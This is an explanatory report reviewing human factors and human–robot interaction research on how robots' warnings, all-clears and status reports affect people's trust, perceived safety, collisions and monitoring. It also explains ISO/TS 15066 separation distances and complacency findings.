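# How robots that announce hazards and safety status affect human trust and oversight

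## What is a robot's safety message, and what does it mean to trust or oversee a robot?

A safety message is anything a robot deliberately says, displays or signals about danger or safety. Warehouse vehicles, robot arms, delivery robots and self-driving cars all give these messages, by voice, light, screen or tone. Research on how people respond draws on human–robot interaction and the older field of human factors, which studies how people work with machines and has decades of experiments on alarms and autopilots.

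A warehouse worker is about to step into an aisle, but stacked boxes block her view. A pallet-carrying robot plays the words "path clear" through its speaker. This is an all-clear, a message that no hazard is present or that an action is safe. "Vehicle approaching" would be a warning, a message that a hazard is present or near. "Turning left" or "rear sensor fault" would be a status report, a message about what the robot is doing, what it will do next, or what it cannot do.

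A wrong warning delays the worker by a few seconds. An all-clear encourages her to skip a precaution she would otherwise take, such as leaning out to look around the boxes, so she could lose a leg if it is wrong. A status report such as "turning left" leaves her to work out whether the turn crosses her path. In practice, these kinds of message overlap. If a robot beeps whenever a vehicle is near, people come to treat its silence as an all-clear, whether or not the designer intended that.

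### From sensor to footstep

Warning a worker about a hazard in an aisle involves a measurement, a decision, a message and an action. The measurement can fail because a laser scanner at ankle height sweeps a flat plane and passes under a truck's raised forks, or because a rack hides whatever is behind it. Software then uses a threshold to decide whether the readings indicate a hazard. Lowering the threshold makes the robot less likely to miss a real vehicle but more likely to warn about loose plastic sheeting. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, point out that designers typically choose the threshold, and that the best choice depends on the likelihood of a hazard and the consequences of each kind of error.

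Even when a robot decides correctly, its wording can mislead. "Path clear" might describe the route the robot is about to drive, while a worker takes it to mean hers. The message might also have been true when the software computed it and false two seconds later. The worker may mishear it over the noise, ignore it, or step out without looking. A wrong all-clear hurts nobody if she looks first. Looking first is part of oversight, which means watching a robot, checking its messages and stepping in when needed.

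One can compare the message with the state of the aisle, without considering the wording or the worker. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements on noisy evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. The theory's own terms are in brackets where they differ from the ones used here.

| | Hazard present | No hazard present |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot warns** | True warning (hit): the worker has reason to stop | False alarm: the worker stops for nothing |
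| **Robot gives an all-clear or stays silent** | Miss: the worker may step in front of a vehicle | True all-clear (correct rejection): the worker can cross safely |

For a given set of sensors, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. How often each occurs also depends on how common hazards are. Status reports don't fit the table well because they describe the robot rather than its surroundings. A robot can truthfully report "all sensors working" and still miss the forklift.

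### Trust, compliance and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Here, that means the worker believes the robot will serve her goals in a place where she could be harmed. She would have no need to trust it if she could see the whole aisle, and little need if nothing there could hurt her.

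Lee and See distinguish this attitude from behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own skill all affect whether the attitude leads to action. Our worker may not trust the robot at all but step into the aisle because she is behind on her orders, or she may trust it fully and look anyway out of habit.

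Lee and See also describe trust as resting on performance, process and purpose. A worker who has heard "path clear" five hundred times without incident has evidence about the robot's performance. If she knows roughly how the scanner works and where it cannot reach, she has evidence about its process. Purpose is why the designers gave the robot a voice, for example to protect pedestrians or to keep its route free of them. Lee and See cite research on human relationships suggesting that trust is more fragile when it rests on reliable performance alone.

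The behaviour itself takes two forms, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system warns or directs. Reliance is not acting, or not checking, when the system is silent or gives an all-clear. For example, if a cockpit system alerts the pilot to ice in the carburettor, a pilot who deals with the ice when the alert comes on is complying, and one who flies on without checking while it stays off is relying. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which students sorted items with the help of a warning light and kept responding to it even when it carried no valid information. He explained it more fully, using the cockpit example, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" more loosely for any dependence on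 a machine, which makes papers on the subject easy to misread.

False alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance, as they did in a 2006 experiment by Dixon and colleagues. In principle, they should reduce only compliance, because they make warnings less dependable. Reliance should fall when an aid misses failures, since its silence is then less dependable. In the experiment, 32 students steered a drifting ball with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge, and for most of them a synthetic voice called out when the gauge left its safe range. One group's aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, so its silence was perfectly dependable, and the experimenters had told the students which kind of error to expect. Yet during the silent stretches these students steered clearly worse than students with a flawless aid, which the researchers take as a sign that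 they were checking the gauge unnecessarily.

That aid made only one kind of error, but real systems make both. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) had 60 students look for a digit in blurred images, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat", either of which could be wrong. When 95% of the red cues were correct, students relied on the green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, students stopped relying on the green ones, although 90% of those were still correct. Compliance with red did not depend on how accurate green was. Neither experiment involved a robot or any danger, so they apply to the warehouse only by analogy. They are still a good reason to measure compliance and reliance separately, because people who hear false warnings from a robot may also lose confidence in its "path clear" messages.

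### Calibration and the two meanings of safe

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how capable the machine is. Lee and See define over-trust as trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and under-trust, which they call distrust, as trust that falls short of them. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

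A person whose trust is well calibrated on average can still trust a robot too much or too little in a particular aisle. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment. A worker with high specificity trusts the robot's front scanner but doubts its rear one, and doubts both when dust fills the air.

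In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) distinguish a robot's trustworthiness from a person's trust in it, and argue that neither can directly measure the other. They want "justified trust", in which the robot's real capabilities meet people's expectations and its behaviour is understandable. This is a position paper with no participants, though the distinction seems hard to dispute.

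Perceived safety is how safe people say they feel near a robot, while actual safety is how likely they are to avoid injury. Injuries are rare in laboratories, so experimenters measure collisions, distances kept or hazards missed instead. *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) cites earlier work in which people felt less safe even though the robot avoided every collision. In the paper's own experiment, 27 young adults played a quiz game with a robot that at times behaved in ways meant to cause discomfort, distrust or a loss of control. Ratings of perceived safety rose and fell with ratings of comfort, control and trust. A robot may therefore score higher on questionnaires about both safety and trust merely because it makes people comfortable.

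### How researchers measure trust and oversight

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty ways of measuring trust in automated systems. Questionnaires are the most common, and the best known is the Jian scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it in work for the US Air Force, described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and published it in a journal in 2000. People rate twelve statements, some about reliability and integrity and others about deception or harmful outcomes. The scale treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension.

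The Jian scale is more popular than the evidence behind it justifies. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review hosted by George Mason University, notes that the developers tested single words but never reported how they turned them into the statements that make up the final scale. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, examined whether the scale pushes answers in one direction, and Kohn and colleagues list positivity bias among its known weaknesses. A high Jian score in a robot study may therefore partly reflect this bias.

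Many robot researchers write their own questions rather than use validated instruments. Among the human–robot studies that *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reviewed, 26.5% used custom questions, 20.6% used validated instruments, and 23.5% combined several measures. Even validated robot scales can measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two of them. On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The other scale, written for industrial work, includes a question about whether the robot's movement made the person uneasy, which is close to a question about perceived safety. A worker could reasonably rate the same robot high on one scale and low on the other.

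The timing of trust measurements also matters, since a questionnaire at the end of a shift will make it hard to see how trust changed when the robot got something wrong. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) addresses this by giving a 14-item scale at five points in the session. However, each round interrupts the task and may change it, as Kohn and colleagues observe of questionnaires in general.

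Experimenters can measure behaviour without interrupting people. To measure compliance, they count how often people act on a warning or follow a robot's directions. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists observing over-trust in evacuations as an established method. To measure reliance and oversight, experimenters count how often a person makes a check, takes over control or catches a failure. Gaze shows where people direct their attention between messages. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, a 2005 drone simulation study, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the raw instrument readings and less at their other tasks. Experimenters can also record how far people stay from a moving robot.

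These behaviors are only indirect measures of trust. A busy person may go along with a machine because she has no attention to spare, and a bored person may check it just for something to do. Reaction times are even harder to interpret. Kohn and colleagues report that a quick decision to accept advice counts as a sign of trust, but so does a slow response to an alarm, because the person is assumed to have stopped paying attention. Monitoring a usually reliable machine too little is called complacency. Distance is also ambiguous, since a worker may stand close to a robot because she trusts it or because the aisle is narrow.

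Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust do not always agree. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites research that found a strong relationship between the two, alongside several studies that found large gaps. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) gives one reason: two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine while one thinks highly of it and the other does not. For a safety message, behaviour is the more telling evidence, because the worker is exposed to harm when she steps into the aisle without checking. The questionnaire helps to explain why she took that step.

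### Reading a trust score

Suppose a warehouse gives its robots a voice, and the workers' average estimate of how often the robots' messages are right rises from 70% to 85%. If 99% of the messages in the robots' logs were right, the workers still trust the robots too little, but the voice has brought their trust closer to the robots' actual accuracy. If only 75% were right, the workers have gone from trusting the robots slightly too little to trusting them too much. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a study that reports only the rise. The Jian scale makes the comparison harder because it measures trust as average agreement with twelve statements, and a robot's logs contain no equivalent measure.

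Wiczorek and colleagues set the accuracy of the cues in their experiment, so they could calculate how well a student would have done by obeying every cue. In all four conditions, the students did worse than that, even though they had both the image and the cue. They gave the cues too little weight and would have made fewer mistakes if they had trusted them more. If the accuracy of the cues had been unknown, the same behaviour might have been mistaken for healthy caution.

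Outside the laboratory, someone has to measure the robot's reliability, and a single percentage is not enough to describe it. In an aisle where a vehicle comes through at one crossing in every hundred, a robot that always announced "path clear" would be right 99% of the time but would miss every vehicle.

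## Do safety messages make people feel safer, and are they safer?

A robot's announcements can make people feel safer or less safe, and there is little evidence on whether they prevent injuries. Three experiments from 2021 and 2023 measured how safe people felt around robots that announced their actions or faults. Only one also counted collisions, and it used a robot in virtual reality.

### A robot that calls for the ball

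In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication*, Lee, Paleja and colleagues (2023) paired people with a robot arm in a version of table-tennis doubles. A machine launched 30 balls per round. Eight landed near the person, eight near the robot, and 14 in a shared zone where either partner could hit them. The person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to swing. In half of the rounds, a speaker on the arm played "Mine" or "Got it" as soon as the cameras detected a ball that the robot would try to return. The robot gave these status reports by voice only.

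The analysis covered 42 people, mostly students. Each played four rounds, with and without the voice, and with a skilled version of the robot and a clumsy one that mistimed about half its strokes. After each round, they completed the Jian trust scale and a questionnaire that included perceived safety. The researchers told them each missed ball would cost them 10 cents, but paid everyone in full.

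People felt less safe when the robot announced its strokes (F(1,124) = 7.070, p = .009). The F value compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation in people's answers, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the announcements had no effect. Trust showed no detectable change (F(1,124) = 0.463, p = .497), though a study of 42 people could have missed a small effect. Trust measured on the same scale dropped clearly when the robot played badly (F(1,124) = 18.687, p < .001), so the scale could detect a large effect. The voice affected how relaxed people felt beside the robot, but they seem to have based their trust on how well it played.

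The team also scored worse with the voice on (p = .037), mainly when the robot was clumsy. In the shared zone, the clumsy version returned only 30% of balls, compared with 65% for the skilled one. "Mine" was therefore an accurate signal that the robot would go for the ball, but a poor guide to whether it would return it. If a player had stood back on hearing it, the team would often have lost the ball.

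Lee and colleagues suggest that 0.6 seconds was too short to both judge the ball's path and process a message. They also suggest that hearing a voice just before a sudden, fast movement may have made people think the robot would override them. They tested neither explanation. The sound of the voice may matter too, as people who heard a female voice rated the robot as safer than did those who heard a male one (p = .011).

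Players could call for the ball themselves, and the robot would yield, but they rarely did. The median was three calls in 30 balls, and 45% of players never called. Some said that speaking was redundant because the arm stopped anyway when they moved in to take the ball. Cameras tracked each player's body, and the software halted the arm if any part of the player's body entered a fixed region around the robot. Before the game, the experimenters had demonstrated that stepping into the robot's space was safe.

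The automatic stop left few collisions for the announcements to prevent, and the researchers did not use collisions as an outcome. Their experiment is good evidence that an announcement can make people uneasy, but it can't show whether the same announcement would protect someone near an arm that does not stop by itself.

The result also may not apply to slower work. Lee and colleagues contrast it with Arai, Kato and Fujita's 2010 study of assembly work, in which signals tied to particular robot movements improved perceived safety. An assembly worker may have several seconds to use such a signal, which could explain the difference, though Lee and colleagues did not vary the time available.

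### Text, lights and gestures from a virtual arm

Experimenters can't ethically let a powerful robot arm hit people to test its warnings. In *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021) instead had 80 people work with a simulated arm in virtual reality. The person and the arm made pin-on badges for ten minutes in alternating steps. The arm placed the parts in a press, and the person turned the press and pulled its lever.

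Half of the participants worked with an arm that communicated through text, lights and movement. A text panel showed what the arm was doing or waiting for, such as the person turning the platform. Lights on its joints were green in normal operation and red when the person departed from the procedure or a collision was close, and a written warning appeared when anyone came too near. The arm could also point at the next object, wave off a wrong action and draw back from the press after finishing a step. The other 40 participants worked with an arm that had none of these features.

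| Average per person | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the arm | 53.6 | 118.8 |
| Badges made | 8.2 | 6.15 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.17 |

People who received the messages collided with the arm less than half as often while doing more work. Dividing the averages gives about 6.5 collisions per badge with messages and about 19 without.

The difference in perceived safety is only 0.16 points, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. Arntz and colleagues report p < .01 for both collisions and perceived safety, but their printed F values correspond to p values of about .02. Their test of perceived safety also adjusts for satisfaction with the virtual workplace, which participants rated after the task, so the messages may have influenced those ratings too. Comparing the two averages directly, using the printed standard deviations, gives a p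 of about .22 for perceived safety, which is easily compatible with chance, and a p far below .001 for collisions. The study therefore offers much better evidence that the messages reduced collisions than that they made people feel safer.

It is harder to tell which messages helped, because the researchers switched them all on together. The warnings may have helped people keep clear of the arm, but the instructions may have helped just as much, since someone who knows the next step has less reason to reach into the press at the wrong moment. Part of the improvement may not come from communication at all, because the arm signalled that it had finished by drawing back from the press, which also moved it away from the person's hands. Participants looked at the text panel for an average of 253 of the 600 seconds, and those who looked longer did not have fewer collisions or make more badges.

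Even with messages, people in the simulation hit the arm more than five times a minute, a rate no factory would accept. A collision only made the hand controller vibrate. Arntz and colleagues expect messages to make a smaller difference with a real arm, partly because participants may not have noticed minor contacts in the simulation. Most participants were also students learning an unfamiliar job for ten minutes. A worker who has made thousands of badges would need less guidance from the arm and might gain less from it.

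### A robot that reports a fault

In the 2021 quiz-game experiment by Akalin and colleagues, the robot gave a status report that soon turned out to be wrong. Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, announced an error and said it could not move. After 30 seconds in sleep mode, it rolled towards the seated participant with an alarming sound, stopped about 0.6 metres away, and opened and closed its hands twice.

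This had no statistically significant effect on perceived safety, which averaged 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.70 during normal play. Trust, however, fell from 85.6% to 74.0%. In the table-tennis study, by contrast, the voice affected perceived safety but had no detectable effect on trust.

Other behaviour had a larger effect on how safe people felt. When the robot came close and repeatedly demanded answers to arithmetic questions, perceived safety fell to 2.97. When it stopped responding to speech and marked correct answers as wrong, perceived safety fell to 2.90 and trust fell to 43.0%. At the end of that round, the robot said a fault in its left microphone was the cause, but many participants did not seem to notice the explanation. Several people pressed a button on their sensor wristband to try to control the robot, one of them seven times.

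Akalin and colleagues think that people tolerated the false report and the strange approach because they were brief and did not spoil the game. Errors are also easier to tolerate in a quiz with a friendly-looking robot, and several participants said they felt comfortable because the experimenter could step in. The condition combined a false statement with a sound, an approach and odd hand movements, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the statement. With only 27 people, it could also have missed a modest drop in perceived safety.

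The wristband recorded skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and the intervals between heartbeats. Akalin and colleagues used these signals to predict whether a person's safety rating was above or below that person's own average. Their best classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the best one based on facial expressions. But they dropped 11 of the 27 people because of poor signals, and they tested the classifier on a quarter of the pooled readings. If neighbouring readings from one person were in both the training and test data, the classifier would do worse on a new person.

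Akalin and colleagues note that the 2010 assembly study found that physiological signals can reveal strain people do not report. But these signals are not simple to interpret. In the quiz game, average heart rate was highest during the first round of normal play, when people rated themselves safest. The researchers suspect that the robot's novelty raised it.

None of these readings measures danger. A worker who hasn't seen an arm swinging towards her may have a perfectly calm pulse.

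### How far away is safe?

International standards for robot arms offer a measure of safety that does not depend on how safe people feel. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far people are from the arm, which slows or stops when someone comes too close. The limit, called the protective separation distance, is the smallest gap that still allows the arm to stop before a person reaches it.

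The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce it as follows:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance. The table explains the other terms using invented values. In this example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards her at 0.5 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

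| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person travels while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 m |
| C | How far part of the body can enter the sensed area before the sensor detects it | C, Zd and Zr together: 0.2 m |
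| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position | |
| **Sp** | **Protective separation distance** | **0.965 m** |

The braking term is divided by two because it assumes that the arm slows at a steady rate, which makes its average speed while braking half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same simplification. It also treats the robot's own position error, around 0.1 millimetres, as negligible, so most of the uncertainty is in the person's position.

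About two-thirds of the distance in the example comes from the person's movement. Her movement also adds to the danger of a faster robot, because she keeps walking while it stops. If the same arm moved at 1 metre per second with the same braking force, it would need 0.6 seconds to stop, and the distance would rise from 0.965 to 1.72 metres.

In practice, protective distances vary widely with such assumptions. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case value in another standard, ISO 13855. They filmed where people stood in two factory cells over several shifts, and for one cell they proposed cutting the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. A larger zone lets the arm move faster, but the arm also stops whenever someone just walks past.

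*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a much slower approach speed of 0.8 metres per second, an arm speed of 0.3 metres per second, and shorter reaction and stopping times. With steady braking, these values give a distance of about 0.35 metres.

Designers have to justify the numbers they choose. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, functional safety standards require validated reaction times that include the slowest case and allow for hardware faults. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gave earlier guidance on applying the method. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066.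 Bajrami and colleagues say the new edition refines the calculation.

Staying a metre apart does not suit every job. The person and the arm in the badge experiment used the same small press, so they could not have kept that distance. ISO/TS 15066 also allows power and force limiting, which permits contact but restricts how hard the arm can push against or hit a person.

### What a message can change

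None of the terms depends on whether the robot says anything. An arm that plays "moving now" still needs 0.075 metres to brake, and the message doesn't make its scanner more accurate. The second part of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) also separates minimum distances, which it lists under safeguards, from status indicators and warning devices, which it lists under control functions.

A message can protect someone only by changing what she does. If the worker in the example hears a warning and slows to 0.8 metres per second, the arm needs 0.645 metres to stop short of her, or 0.325 metres if she stands still. She might also step back, which would increase the actual gap without changing the required distance.

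A designer can't count on a warning to slow someone down, so a robot's fixed safety zone has to be large enough for a person who keeps walking at full speed. ISO/TS 15066 also permits systems that measure people's speed and recalculate the required distance as they move. In such a system, a warning that slows someone down can let the robot work closer to them, but only because the sensors have confirmed that they slowed down.

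Messages can also make people less safe. If the arm gives an all-clear and the worker hurries forward at 2 metres per second, the required distance becomes 1.125 metres. That is 0.16 metres more than the robot allows for, which would use up most of its 0.2-metre margin even though its sensors and brakes were working as designed. Some designers allow for faster movement from the start. The experiments in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, for example, assumed that people could move at up to 2 metres per second.

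A warning is most useful if it reaches people early enough for them to change what they are doing. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a system by Grushko and colleagues that gives such warnings through gloves. Three depth cameras track the worker's hands, and the gloves vibrate when a hand is in the robot's planned path. In user studies, people finished their tasks more efficiently than with the original set-up. That doesn't prove the gloves reduce injuries, but people can tell from the vibration which movement to change. When they got the message "Mine" in the table-tennis game, they had to work that out themselves in a fraction of a second.

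### When feeling and safety diverge

Only the badge experiment measured both how safe people felt and how often they collided. Collisions fell by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another, while perceived safety rose by only about a quarter of one. Arntz and colleagues did not report whether the people who felt safest also collided least, so their results can't show whether a worker's sense of safety is a good guide to her own risk.

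In the table-tennis game, people felt less safe with the voice on, although the same automatic stop protected them in every round. This suggests that their sense of safety didn't match the actual danger, but without collision data that is an inference from the design. The quiz game, in which the robot said it could not move and then approached, didn't measure physical outcomes either. Akalin and colleagues cite a clearer example of this mismatch, in which a robot made people feel less safe even though it had no collisions, but that finding is about collision avoidance rather than messages.

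The 2026 studies of factory cells and shared workspaces concern distances and robot motion, so they neither confirm nor overturn these results. One of them, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, recorded how long the robot spent closer to people than the protective distance allowed, which would be a practical measure for future experiments. A factory that adds warning lights to its robots could record this time and survey its workers before and after the change to find out whether they are safer and whether they feel safer.

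## Do people watch a robot less when it reports on itself?

People often watch a machine less when it keeps them informed, but this depends a lot on what it tells them. In a 2019 driving experiment, people spent a third less time looking at the road when the car announced obstacles. In a 2017 convoy simulation, supervisors were less likely to accept a planning program's bad advice when the program displayed a reason for it. Whether less watching is dangerous depends on how often the machine misses something and whether the person would have noticed it.

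### What counts as complacency

When a warehouse worker shares an aisle with a pallet robot, every glance at it takes time away from picking orders. After a month without trouble, she will probably look at it less, and if she looks too rarely, she may become complacent. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, most definitions require both that a person monitors a system less than she should and that something goes wrong as a result. By these definitions, a worker who checks the robot once an hour isn't complacent if hourly checks are enough.

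*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review connects it with automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated aid, which leads people to overlook problems the aid doesn't mention and to follow its wrong advice. In the studies reviewed, automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

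Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested these two errors separately in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). Their automation worked correctly for a while before its first failure, when it gave either wrong advice or none.

Reliable systems make complacency more likely, according to research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, particularly when nothing explains the system's behaviour. In one of the studies it describes, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), a study of eye movements during supervision, notes that supervisors of efficient systems have very little to do, but the few interventions they make are critical.

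### Watching falls even without messages

People can stop checking a robot that never reports on itself. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day they chose between a trip into the jungle, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row, and anyone who chose the jungle on those days lost the cat.

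| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The cat died for 58% of participants. Most of the rise in trust came in the first week, after about three checks per person.

Before the trip, each person had watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. Initial trust was 3.5 after the bad video and 6.5 after the good one, but within a week the gap shrank to less than a point. Neither the video nor the reviews had a detectable effect on how often people checked or whether the cat survived. This resembles the evacuation experiments, in which people followed a robot they had just seen fail.

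Ullrich and colleagues call this over-trust, but it isn't clear that people trusted the robot too much. It fed the cat on 25 of 28 days, so an average trust score of 7.8 out of 10 in the third week doesn't seem excessive. How people spaced their checks may have mattered more. Someone who drove to the village every third day would have made about 2.3 checks a week, which was the week-three average, and one of those checks would have fallen during the failure. The cat was also imaginary, and the jungle videos were a small reward for neglecting it. Still, the study is a reason for caution about research on messages. It shows that checks can fall by more than a quarter in three weeks without any messages, so a warehouse that adds a voice to its robots and then sees workers look at them less can't assume the voice was responsible.

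### A car that announces obstacles

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) did include a comparison without messages. Thirty drivers at the University of Michigan each took three ten-minute trips in a simulated car that drove itself along a two-lane highway at 70 miles per hour. The car could not steer around a stopped vehicle, so the driver had to take over when one was in the car's lane. Each trip included four stopped vehicles, two or three of them in that lane. If the driver did nothing, the car made an emergency stop.

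During each trip, the drivers also searched a touchscreen for a Q among Os. They earned one point per completed search. They lost 15 points if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or an emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

On one trip the car gave no messages. On another, it played "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before reaching each stopped vehicle. On the remaining trip, it played this warning 6.5 seconds ahead, then at five seconds added either "Take control now" if the vehicle was in the driver's lane or "No action needed" if it was in the other lane. Petersen and colleagues call the messages aids to situational awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. In this report's terms, "Stopped vehicle ahead" is a warning and "No action needed" is an all-clear,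 so the study is an unusually direct test of safety messages.

| | No messages | Warning only | Warning, then instruction or all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Time from the stopped vehicle appearing to takeover | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from the stopped vehicle at the lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |
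| Self-rated situational awareness | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |

Both kinds of message raised trust and reduced watching. Over ten minutes, drivers looked at the road for about 108 seconds without messages and 72 to 75 seconds with them. Heart rate and its variability showed no clear difference. Drivers rated their awareness highest on the trip with instructions and all-clears, even though they looked at the road less than they did without messages. They may well have understood the situation better, since the messages gave them all the information they needed, but their awareness then depended on the messages being correct.

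The takeover times are harder to interpret. Drivers took control earliest with the warning alone, on average about a second before it was due, although Petersen and colleagues had expected them to be most cautious with no messages. With the added instruction, drivers took control later and changed lanes only 85 metres from the stopped vehicle, or 2.7 seconds away at that speed. The two trips with messages differed significantly in both when drivers took control and when they changed lanes, but neither trip differed significantly from the one without messages.

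Petersen and colleagues count the late lane changes as trusting behaviour, because the drivers waited for the car to tell them what to do. Changing lanes later also left a smaller safety margin. Drivers had an incentive to wait, because they were not penalised until they were within 76 metres and every extra second at the touchscreen could earn points.

The car's messages had an estimated effect of 0.32 extra searches on the drivers' other task, from a base of about 145 (p = .81). The paper's tables therefore don't support a summary in the University of Michigan's *News about Human-Robot Interaction & Teaming*, which reports that drivers did better on that task when the car gave them more information. Drivers who trusted the car more did complete more searches, mainly on the trip with instructions and all-clears (t = 3.02, p of about .005). However, the experiment varied the messages, not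 the drivers' trust, so drivers may have rated the car more highly because they were doing well at the searches.

It is also unclear what drivers gained by looking away from the road. The messages freed about 36 seconds per trip, enough for about ten more searches at the drivers' average pace, but there is no sign of a gain that large. The statistical model adjusts for trust, which the messages raised, so it may understate the benefit.

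In this experiment, accurate messages made drivers look at the road less. Because the messages were never wrong, the experiment could not measure how many of those drivers would have hit a vehicle that the car failed to announce.

### Telling people what the robot is meant to do

An explanation given in advance may also let people look away from the robot, at least for a while. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people supervised a small robot as it drove across a map about a metre wide. They had to press a button if it entered a certain type of square, such as one showing a comet on a map of space. At the same time, they played Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing snake away from the walls and its own body. They could not pause the game, so they risked crashing the snake whenever they looked at the robot.

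All participants heard that they should press the button if the robot hit a comet, and half also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid comets. The experimenter gave this explanation, not the robot, so the study is only indirect evidence about a robot that explains itself. Each person watched three runs of about a minute, each on a different map, and the robot made at most one error per run.

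Rosenthal and Carter wanted to measure neglect tolerance, here meaning how willing a person is to leave a robot alone while doing something else. They counted key presses and lost games during 20-second windows around the points where the robot might make an error, but didn't track where people looked. More key presses and fewer lost games suggested that a person was paying attention to the game.

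The explanation had no significant effect across the whole experiment. On the first two maps, people who had heard it pressed more keys and lost fewer games than those who had not, but the difference had disappeared by the third map. The evidence for this pattern is modest. The interaction between map and explanation was significant for key presses (p = .045) and lost games (p = .014), but the difference was not significant on any single map. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the change could come from growing familiarity with the robot, practice at the game or the maps themselves. Rosenthal and Carter favour familiarity, suggesting that people had worked out for themselves how the robot behaved by the third run.

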